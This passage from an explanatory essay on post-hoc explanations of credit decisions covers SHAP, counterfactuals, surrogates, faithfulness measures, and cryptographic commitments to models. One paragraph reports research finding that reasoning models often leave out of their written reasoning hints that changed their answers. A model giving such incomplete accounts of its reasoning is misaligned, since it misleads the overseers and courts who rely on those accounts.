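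Datta, Sen and Zick of Carnegie Mellon University had already addressed this problem in 2016 with a method called Quantitative Input Influence. The university's announcement, *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016), gives the example of a moving company that uses hiring software. Men can on average lift more, so both gender and strength correlate with being hired. To test whether gender itself influences the decision on one candidate, the method changes only the candidate's gender, as in an audit with paired applications. It can also measure the influence of a set of inputs, such as age and income together, and it averages an input's effect over many such sets, as Shapley values do. Lundberg and Lee count it among the methods that SHAP unifies.

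An explanation also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. In a lending version of a mathematical example from Sarpong and Commey, a rule adds ten points for applicants who have both a steady job and savings. Each accounts for five points when an applicant with both is compared with someone who has neither, but savings account for all ten when the comparison is with someone who has a steady job but no savings. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), the official commentary on American credit rules leaves lenders a similar choice. To find the main reasons for a refusal, they may compare the applicant with all applicants or only with those who narrowly passed.

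### Why trees are fast

An exact calculation requires the expected score for every possible set of known inputs, and $d$ inputs have $2^d$ such sets. That means four scores for two inputs, about a million for 20, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for the 100 inputs of the lender's 500-tree ensemble. For most models, practitioners therefore estimate the result from a random sample of orders or sets.

The calculation can be shortened when the model is made of decision trees. To find the expected score when the credit history is unknown, a program follows the branch that fits the applicant at each split on a known feature, such as income. At a split on credit history, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many past borrowers went each way. Repeating this for each of the $2^d$ sets would still take too long, so Tree SHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, handles all the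 sets in a single pass by recording what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each branch. It then adds up the results for the separate trees, which additivity permits.

For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and a depth of at most $D$ splits, this cuts the number of steps from the order of $TL2^d$ to the order of $TLD^2$. If each of the lender's trees has eight leaves and is three splits deep, the calculation takes about 500 × 8 × 3² = 36,000 steps instead of 5 × 10³³. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction by 1,000 trees, each ten splits deep, in 0.08 seconds.

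The shortcut works when the model's output is a score, but not when it is a yes-or-no decision. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact values are intractable when an ensemble's output is the winner of a vote. The lender can therefore quickly explain what share of its 500 trees voted for approval, but no known method quickly computes exact values for the resulting decision in every case. Exact values are also intractable for neural networks, even very simple ones. For the conditional version, exact values are hard to compute even for a single tree when the averages come from a real dataset, so Tree SHAP's weighting by branches only approximates them.

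If a points scorecard's inputs are independent, each Shapley value is the input's weight multiplied by how far the applicant's value is from the average. But *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that if a logistic regression converts the total into a probability, calculating Shapley values exactly becomes #P-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as the counting problems that make ensembles hard to analyse.

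### Counterfactual search

The refused applicant may not care how 22 points divide between two inputs. They may want to know what would have got them the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering that question directly, by searching for a similar application that the model would approve. They look for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

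where $x$ is the real application, $x'$ is the altered one, $y'$ is the score it should reach (here 60) and $d$ measures how much has changed. The search starts with a small $\lambda$, finds the best $x'$, and raises $\lambda$ until the altered application comes close enough to 60 points. Running it again from other starting points can produce other answers.

Euros and missed payments have no common unit, so the distance needs a conversion. Wachter and colleagues suggest

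$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical applicant is from the median on input $k$. A difference of €5,000 counts for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only a few inputs, which are easier to explain in a letter.

For the applicant with 40 points, the search might find two answers:

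- "If you had earned €34,000 instead of €24,000, we would have approved your loan."
- "If you had had no missed payments instead of two, we would have approved your loan."

Both are true, and the lender decides which to send. It can also justify calling either one the nearest. Suppose the median absolute deviation is €8,000 for income and one missed payment for history. The change in income then has a distance of 10,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 and the change in history has a distance of 2, so income is nearer. But if the lender calculates the deviation only among people who want small loans, and it is €4,000 for their incomes, the distance for income doubles to 2.5 and history is nearer. The choice affects what the applicant does next. If the missed payments are a clerical error, the letter about history would lead them to check the record, while the letter about income would lead them to look for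 a better-paid job.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a case in which the lender has more to hide. A 30-year-old woman earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and five altered versions of her application would succeed. The one with the fewest changes raises her income by €3,000 and changes her gender to male. If the lender uses a distance formula instead of counting changes, the nearest version raises her income by €1,000, gives her a permanent job and makes her a year older. The two versions' distances differ only slightly (1.025 against 1.044), but that difference lets the lender choose a respectable-looking measure after seeing the results and never mention gender.

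A counterfactual that changes a protected characteristic shows that the decision depended on it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves the characteristic unchanged doesn't show that the decision was independent of it, since each counterfactual describes only some of the inputs that matter. They tested their search for counterfactuals on a neural network that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, which the data coded as 0 for white students and 1 for black students. To bring one black student up to an average prediction, the search raised their earlier grades slightly and changed their race to −0.3. That value is impossible, so a usable search has to restrict its answers to possible values, but the result still showed that the network relied on race.

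Counterfactuals also assume that everything else stays the same, which it rarely does. Barocas and colleagues point out that somebody who changes jobs to earn more resets their length of employment to zero. A model that uses both inputs might reject them again, even though they did what the letter suggested. Somebody who waits for a raise may need a smaller one than the letter states.

An applicant also cannot use an attribution as a substitute for a counterfactual. A clean record would bring the refused applicant to at least 60 points, not the 49 that their history's Shapley value of −9 might suggest. The Shapley value compares their history with that of a mixed pool of applicants, many of whom have also missed payments, while a counterfactual compares it with a clean record.

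### Surrogate models

A surrogate model imitates the lender's model across all applications, not just around one case as LIME does. The lender, or an auditor, takes a large set of applications, records the model's decision on each, and trains a simple model, such as a short list of rules, to predict those decisions rather than who repays. Hinns and colleagues describe the usual test of success as fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the original model's decisions on other data.

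Suppose a list of five rules reproduces 94% of the ensemble's decisions on 2,000 test applications, half from each group. The rate could be 98% for group A and 90% for group B, so the list would describe the lender's treatment of group B much less accurately. The refused applicant might also be among the 6% whose decisions the list gets wrong. The surrogate would then approve them, and its rules would explain a decision the lender never made. A surrogate is therefore better suited to giving a regulator an overview than to giving an applicant reasons. Surrogates with similar fidelity can also differ in how fair they make the lender look.

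### What the methods need

| Method | The question it answers | What the provider has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which inputs matter most for applications close to this one? | Outputs for a few thousand variants |
| Shapley values by sampling | How much did each input move this score away from the average? | Outputs for many variants, and a sample of typical applications |
| Tree SHAP | The same | The trees, with the number of past borrowers at each branch |
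| Counterfactual search | What change would have reversed this decision? | Outputs for many altered applications; for a neural network, gradients make the search faster |
| Surrogate model | Which simple rule comes closest to the whole model? | Outputs for a large, realistic set of applications |

Only Tree SHAP requires white-box access. An auditor who can send unlimited queries could run the other methods without seeing the model, but a refused applicant can't send 5,000 variants of their application. In practice the lender runs the method, so it also picks the neighbourhood, the comparison group and the distance formula.

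### When a language model decides

These methods suit a model that turns a fixed list of inputs into one number, as some language models do. *Shapley in Context* (2026) finds that Shapley values give sensible results when a language model takes financial text and returns a measure of risk.

Even then, the calculation requires many calls to the model. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, gave four small open models a list of facts about each loan applicant and asked for the probability of repayment. With 21 inputs, a rough estimate of the Shapley values took about 440 calls per applicant, and Kernel SHAP would have taken about 2,200.

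*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that the randomness in a language model's answers breaks the efficiency guarantee. In the refusal example, the score with both inputs known enters the calculation twice, once for income and once for history. If the model returned 40 the first time and 44 the second, income would still get −13 but history would get −7, and the values would add up to −20 instead of −22. The paper restores the guarantee by storing the first answer to each question and reusing it. However, the explanation then describes only one set of answers, and another set might give a different explanation.

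Free text also raises the question of what counts as an input. Single words often mean little out of context, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) assigns influence to whole sentences of the prompt. The model's own output also becomes input. If a model writes an assessment of an applicant that ends with "refuse", everything it wrote earlier is part of the input for that last word. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution to those earlier words can correctly explain the next word. But it would not help the applicant, who wants to know what in their application led to the assessment.

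Another method is to ask the model to explain itself. AlMarri and colleagues also asked each model whether each numerical input pushed its predictions up, down or neither way. When the models had to give a reason as well, their answers matched the Shapley values for between 29% and 57% of inputs on average, compared with 33% for guessing. These models were weak by current standards, with at most nine billion parameters, and their predictions were only slightly better than chance. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested what were then frontier models by asking them for counterfactuals. The changes they named would nearly always have reversed their decisions, but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually named one too small to reverse the decision.

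Lenders can use language models more modestly, to turn a list of Shapley values into a readable letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) concludes that they are better suited to this than to ranking the inputs on their own. But a fluent letter may convince people even where it doesn't match the Shapley values. Developers usually guard against this by giving the language model only the few most important inputs and telling it not to invent figures, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes.

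## Can a post-hoc explanation serve as evidence?

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to use the lender's explanation in court to show that the lender relied on a wrong record or a proxy for group membership. To count as evidence, an explanation should stay the same when the calculation is repeated and should not be contradicted by other reasonable methods, but feature attributions often fail both tests.

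### Repeating the calculation

LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP work from random variants of an application, so a second run can give different numbers. Drawing more variants reduces this problem, and Tree SHAP avoids it because it does not sample. Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a small change to the application can also alter an explanation greatly while the prediction stays the same.

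Retraining can also make explanations unstable. Training programs make random choices that depend on a starting number called the seed. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated and predict default equally well. With one seed, the lender's model may rely mostly on income, and with another, mostly on the ratio. The two models are equally accurate, but one produces a letter citing low income and the other a letter citing high debts.

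In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that when equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. A ranking that stays the same for both models must misrepresent one of them or declare a tie. The proof takes only a few lines, and they checked it by computer.

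They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. How often a given pair of inputs swaps ranks is less clear, because two of their tables report rates of 48% and 0% for what appear to be the same settings. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties as ties, so that a letter would name income and debt jointly if they tied. But this average describes the models as a group rather than the single model the lender used. The remedy suits a lender that also averages the 25 models' scores to make its decisions.

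An explanation can still be evidence about a past decision even if its values change when the model is retrained. Anyone with the exact model that refused the applicant can run Tree SHAP with the same settings and get the same values. The lender therefore has to keep its old models.

### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

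The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but did not expect different methods to produce the same numbers. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured agreement on the top inputs, their order and their sign. If one method ranks an applicant's inputs as income, history, savings and another ranks them as history, income, savings, their feature agreement is 100% because both lists contain the same three inputs. Their rank agreement is 33% because only savings has the same position in both.

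The researchers compared six methods, which make 15 pairs. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each COMPAS defendant, the two methods in 10 of those pairs ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 10% among the top 11 words. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered, but two gradient-based methods' rankings of individual pixels were almost uncorrelated.

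Two methods can disagree about the same model and both be right, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares the applicant with an average. But people who use these methods seldom choose between them by considering what each one measures. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of the answers, they either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

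### An impossibility theorem

Even a method that everyone agrees to use may not answer the applicant's question. Suppose a model scores people on income alone, the average score is 62, and an applicant who earns €24,000 gets 40. Income then has a Shapley value of −22. The score could rise with income around €24,000, or it could fall there and rise steeply later, which keeps the average at 62. Income gets −22 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from that number whether a small raise would help.

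Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a theorem about every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

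Take an application $x$, one of its inputs, and a range of values extending a distance $\delta$ either side of the applicant's. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be two patterns that the output might follow within that range, such as rising and falling. Someone looks at the attribution $\Phi$ and uses any rule $h$ to decide between them, where $h$ is the probability of choosing $g_1$. The rule's specificity and sensitivity are its worst success rates for each pattern:

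$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in F_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in F_1}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

where $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the sets of models that follow $g_0$ and $g_1$ within the range, $\mu$ is the baseline and $\inf$ means the lowest value over the set. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Spec}\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}$$

A person who ignores the attribution and chooses $g_1$ with probability 0.3 already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so no rule based on the attribution can do better.

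The theorem has two conditions. First, the input can take values beyond the range on both sides, and the baseline includes some of them. Second, the class of possible models contains every model that follows the chosen pattern inside the range and any continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but the lender's trees don't because their scores move in steps. The income example still works for the trees.

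SHAP is both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken when they describe the theorem as a proof that these properties cannot coexist. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not mean that SHAP is always as bad as guessing. For a linear model, SHAP gives the right direction. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients, because their values need not add up to the gap.

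However, the worst case is not rare. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images. To find the right answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each case, varied one input and looked at the outputs. An auditor with black-box access could run the same test without using attributions.

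### When one input copies another

Attributions are especially hard to use as evidence of discrimination by proxy, where a model disadvantages a group through an input that stands in for membership in that group. Suppose that in the lender's data, postcode and income each determine the other exactly. An applicant scores 40, and the average score is 62. The table gives the Shapley values for three models whose scores would agree for every real applicant.

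| What the model uses | Interventional SHAP: income, postcode | Conditional SHAP: income, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | −22, 0 | −11, −11 |
| Postcode only | 0, −22 | −11, −11 |
| Both, with equal weight | −11, −11 | −11, −11 |

For the model that uses only income, the interventional version changes each input separately. Changing the postcode does nothing, so income gets all 22 points. The conditional version measures how the score the lender expects changes as it learns each fact. If the lender learns the income first, the expected score falls by 22, and the postcode adds nothing. If it learns the postcode first, it can work out the income, so the expected score falls by 22 and the income adds nothing. The average over both orders is −11 for each input.

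Suppose that most people in the poorer postcodes belong to group B. All three models refuse the same people and harm group B equally, yet the interventional value for postcode ranges from 0 to −22. A value of zero therefore doesn't rule out discrimination by proxy. The conditional value is −11 for all three models, including the first, which doesn't use postcodes, so it can't prove that the lender used them.

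The conditional version can also give credit to an unused input that is only an imperfect copy of a used one. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index. The conditional version still gave credit to body mass index because it was correlated with inputs the model did use, such as waist size. They see this as a way to detect bias, but add that a simple analysis of correlations can also find inputs that stand in for an excluded one.

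The result also depends on which inputs the auditor counts, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. If the auditor leaves out postcode, the conditional value of income goes from −11 to −22, although the model is the same. Two fairness audits of one model could therefore report different figures for a sensitive input, depending on whether the auditor also counted a copy of that input.

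Experts disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional version. According to Sarpong and Commey, some researchers recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose because the conditional one treats correlation as cause. Others prefer the conditional version for managing risk because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. An auditor looking for proxies can avoid the dispute by comparing approval rates between groups, checking how well each input predicts group membership, and asking whether the lender has a good reason to use that input.

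### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

An auditor might hope to settle arguments between explanations by scoring each one for faithfulness, that is, for how accurately it represents the model. But there are many such scores, and they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why with the help of three measures:

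$$\mathrm{Infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{Comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the model's support for its decision, $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a change to the inputs. $R$ is the set of inputs given as the main reasons in the explanation. In $x^{R}$ only those inputs remain, and in $x^{\setminus R}$ they are removed.

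Infidelity is the average squared error in using the attributions to predict how the score will change. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the inputs named in the explanation remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those inputs are removed. A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues give a numerical example with four inputs, which could be an applicant's income, credit history, savings and job. The model's support for refusal is 20. Replacing one input at a time with a neutral value lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations compete:

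| Attributions, in that order | Two main reasons | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Income, history | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | History, savings | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Savings, job | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first predicts the effect of every single change exactly, but its two inputs, income and history, produce only 1 of the 20 points on their own. The second explanation's inputs, history and savings, produce 7 on their own, the most of the three pairs. The third is the most comprehensive, because the score drops to 1 without savings and job. The results conflict because the model combines its inputs, so the effect of one depends on which others are present.

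On this account, none of the three measures is defective. A list of reasons can mean that the listed inputs were enough for the decision, that the decision depended on them, or that changing each one would have a certain effect. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't specify which meaning applies, so someone has to choose one that suits how the explanation will be used before anyone can check whether the explanation is true.

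Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and names those with the largest shares. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

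The choice of reference profile matters because a notice is meant to explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their procedure with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues would use one close to the approval threshold, because applicants want to know where they fell short of approval, and approval doesn't require a very favourable profile.

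They find the treatment of combined effects harder to justify. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 of the 4 combined points to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

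Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two defects is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one would then change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that covers both cases. A lender that names reasons by either method should therefore have to say which question the notice answers.

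### When the provider and the applicant want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* on the difference between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone shares a goal, as when a developer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation available. In an adversarial setting, the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, so a lender that expects a lawsuit does not want to give the most informative explanation.

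Many explanations can fit the same decision, which matters a great deal in an adversarial setting. With a common kind of black-box model trained on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Changing the model also changes the explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even where the predictions matched. A lender can defend its choice of model, method and comparison group as reasonable, and no correct explanation exists for a judge to check the result against.

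Researchers have shown that providers can design explanations to hide bias. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) concludes that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model is fair.

Bordt and colleagues argue that appointing an examiner to check a lender's explanations would make the explanations redundant. To find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must at least be able to send the model applications and see its decisions. With that access, the examiner can also measure approval rates by group, or change one input and see whether the decision changes, without relying on the lender's explanations. Access to the source code and training data would let the examiner confirm that the lender ran its explanation method properly, but not that it was the right method.

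The argument is strong for a regulator that wants to know whether the lender discriminates. It is weaker for the refused applicant, who can't query the model and may have nothing but the letter. It is also weaker for rare faults that nobody thought to look for, because direct tests can miss them. A strange explanation can help the examiner decide where to look, even if it proves nothing by itself.

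### Uses that survive the criticism

Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging because a developer doesn't have to take them on trust. When LIME gave weight to the word "Posting" in a classifier of religious newsgroups, the developers could count how often the word appeared in each class and confirm the fault from the data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. It also proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less, which would make the explanations somewhat less confusing for developers.

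A regulator could also prescribe the explanation method, which American credit rules do not do. A mandatory method with a fixed comparison group would stop a lender from trying several methods and choosing a convenient explanation, and would let an inspector repeat the calculation. Bordt and colleagues object that the lender would still choose the model, and that models of similar accuracy can have different explanations. In their German credit example, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for another. That seems less damaging than they suggest, because models that treat hypothetical applicants differently should have different explanations. A harder problem for the regulator is that any single method addresses only one of the questions that Shanklin and colleagues distinguish.

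The most promising use of post-hoc explanations is recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision. Anyone with access to the model can check the statement "If you had earned €34,000, we would have approved your loan" with one query. The statement remains true even if many other changes would also have worked. It isn't evidence that income was the real reason for the refusal, but an applicant who wants the loan may not need such evidence.

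Attributions are less reliable guides to recourse. Chen and colleagues tested them with a logistic regression trained on loans from the American company LendingClub. They set each applicant's inputs to the average, one by one, starting with those SHAP ranked most important. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than the conditional one. For this type of model the test almost guarantees that result, because an input's interventional value is exactly the change from setting it to the average. Bilodeau and colleagues' poor results with neural networks better indicate what to expect from complicated models.

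### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that providers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. As Leonelli summarises the case, post-hoc explanations are unstable, often misrepresent the model and provide no formal guarantee of accountability. A short list of rules is its own explanation, which removes the problems of instability and misrepresentation.

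The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues attribute the interest in post-hoc methods to the fact that complex models often predict better. The size of the loss in accuracy depends on the data, and sometimes there is none. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, linear regression performed about as well as a random forest on two medical datasets. These are small tables with a few dozen inputs at most, so the results are weak evidence about images or text, but a lender's data look much more like these tables. The lender can measure the loss by training both kinds of model on its own records. If the ensemble makes one more correct decision in every 200, that is 50 more a year among the lender's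 10,000 applicants, and a regulator can weigh that gain against the benefit of reasons that everyone can check.

Even a readable model can rely on a proxy. In the example with the copied postcode, the lender could publish a rule that mentions only income, and group B would get the same results as under a rule based on postcodes. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing them in an adversarial setting.

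Leonelli objects that Rudin's advice comes too late for many organisations because they now rely on large language models, which a decision tree cannot replace. That is true for drafting letters or reading case files, but a lender that scores a fixed table of facts can still use one. For cases that involve text, Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract the facts, a network of explicit probabilities drawn up by experts to reach the conclusion, and a language model to put the result into words. An applicant could then challenge a particular step. Leonelli acknowledges that the weak point is translating text into the network's variables, which still depends on the language model.

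### Reasons written by language models

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer. A court that treats it as a record of how the model reached its decision could therefore be misled. Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, so an accurate account would mention the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those models are now old, and the rates may differ for current ones.

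The 2025 loan experiment by AlMarri and colleagues offers only doubtful support for the same conclusion. Small models' statements about their inputs often failed to match the Shapley values, but those values can have the wrong sign for the effect of a small change, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a statement was false. The tests in which models usually named a change too small to reverse their decisions are easier to interpret, because a researcher can make the change and check the new decision.

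An auditor can test a model's written reason by changing the input it cites. If a language model recommends refusing a loan because of two missed payments, the auditor can delete the missed payments and run the application again, several times if the answers vary. If the recommendation stays the same, the missed payments were not necessary for the refusal. If it changes, they mattered, but the explanation may still have omitted another factor, such as the applicant's name.

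## What does a cryptographic commitment prove?

Rerunning an explanation or a test checks a decision only if the auditor has the model that made it. If the fictional lender expected a lawsuit, it could train a fairer model and give the court that one instead. Publishing the real model in advance would prevent the swap, but rivals could then copy it. The lender can publish a commitment to the model instead. A commitment is a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it, so the lender can't change the secret later.

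Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. Outsiders can't read the document, and the lender can't replace it. Nobody has to guard the commitment, since anyone can keep a copy of the published value. When a court wants to see the model, the lender hands over the file and an opening key, and the court checks that together they produce the value published earlier.

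A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about its contents, and binding if its maker can't open it to show different contents.

### Hash commitments

The simplest commitments use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. The same file gives the same string every time, and a hash is binding because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string.

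The hash may not hide the committed value, though. Suppose the lender publishes the hash of its approval threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100. A rival can hash all 101 numbers and see which one matches. The lender therefore has to add a long random number, which serves as the opening key, before hashing. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) appends 256 random bits to each message. Each threshold then has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, far too many for the rival to try.

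### Pedersen commitments

A Pedersen commitment hides its contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. The formula is

$$C=g^{m}h^{r} \bmod p$$

where $m$ is the secret value, $r$ is a random number, $p$ is a prime number, and $g$ and $h$ are fixed public numbers. The expression "mod $p$" means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$.

Suppose $p$ = 23, $g$ = 4 and $h$ = 9. To commit to the value 3, the lender picks a random number, say 5. Dividing 4³ by 23 leaves a remainder of 18, and dividing 9⁵ by 23 leaves 8. The product of these remainders is 18 × 8 = 144. Dividing 144 by 23 leaves 6, which the lender publishes.

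But 6 also opens as the value 0 with the random number 4, because 4⁰ × 9⁴ = 6,561 leaves 6 as well. In fact, every value from 0 to 10 has a random number that produces 6. (The powers of 4 and 9 repeat after 11 steps, so these are the only values the small example can distinguish.)

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

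Someone who sees only the 6 can't tell which of the eleven columns the lender used, because all of them fit equally well. The commitment is therefore perfectly hiding. But a lender with this table could commit to 3 and later claim it had committed to 0.

To build the table, the lender must know how the two public numbers are related. Here 4⁸ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, so adding 1 to the random number has the same effect as adding 8 to the value. The two openings equal 4⁴³ and 4³², which leave the same remainder because their exponents differ by 11 and 4¹¹ leaves 1. With $p$ = 23, anyone can find the exponent 8 by trying every power of 4. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent. Finding a second opening is just as hard, because anyone who had two openings could calculate the exponent from them.

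The lender must therefore not choose $g$ and $h$ itself, since it could pick a pair whose relation it already knew. A standard method can derive both from a public text instead. A large quantum computer could also find the exponent and forge openings, but old commitments would still reveal nothing about their contents. Frankle and colleagues consider this kind of unconditional secrecy important for national security, where a leak could be catastrophic. To commit to a whole model this way, the lender would hash the file and commit to the hash.

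### Proving something about a hidden value

A commitment on its own shows only that the lender fixed something by a certain date. The lender might have sealed a meaningless file, or might destroy the opening key when a court asks for it. The court could then assume the worst about the contents, as American courts may when a party destroys electronic evidence. Kroll and colleagues would rather have the lender prove facts about the contents while they are still secret.

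A zero-knowledge proof lets a lender show that a statement is true without revealing anything else to whoever checks the proof. An honest lender can always prove a true statement, while a dishonest one has practically no chance of passing off a false one.

The small numbers illustrate how this is possible. Suppose the lender committed to the value 3 in January and published 6. In June it commits to 3 again, this time with the random number 6, and publishes 8. To show that the value hasn't changed, it announces that the random number went up by 1, and anyone can check that 6 × 9 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 8. If the lender had changed the value, the two commitments would also differ by a factor that is a power of 4. To disguise that factor as a power of 9, the lender would need the exponent that nobody can find when the numbers are large. The public learns that the value is the same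 without learning what it is. A full zero-knowledge proof would also hide the change in the random number.

### The protocol of Kroll and colleagues

Kroll and colleagues use these tools to establish procedural regularity, which they break down into four guarantees:

- The provider applied the same rule in each decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the decisions would concern.
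- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random choice.

The idea comes from American constitutional law. In 1894 the Supreme Court held that a woman had received due process because general laws, rather than laws aimed at her, had determined her rights. A computerised rule can break this principle while looking general. A corrupt tax official who wanted to investigate one critic could give extra weight to people with the critic's postcode, gender and birth month. If the authority has to commit to its rule before it receives the tax returns, the official can't tailor the rule to the critic's return.

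At the lender, the protocol would work like this:

1. Before it accepts any applications, the lender commits to its rule, including the model, the threshold and the code that applies them. It publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. For each application, it commits to the data it used and to the result.
3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result.
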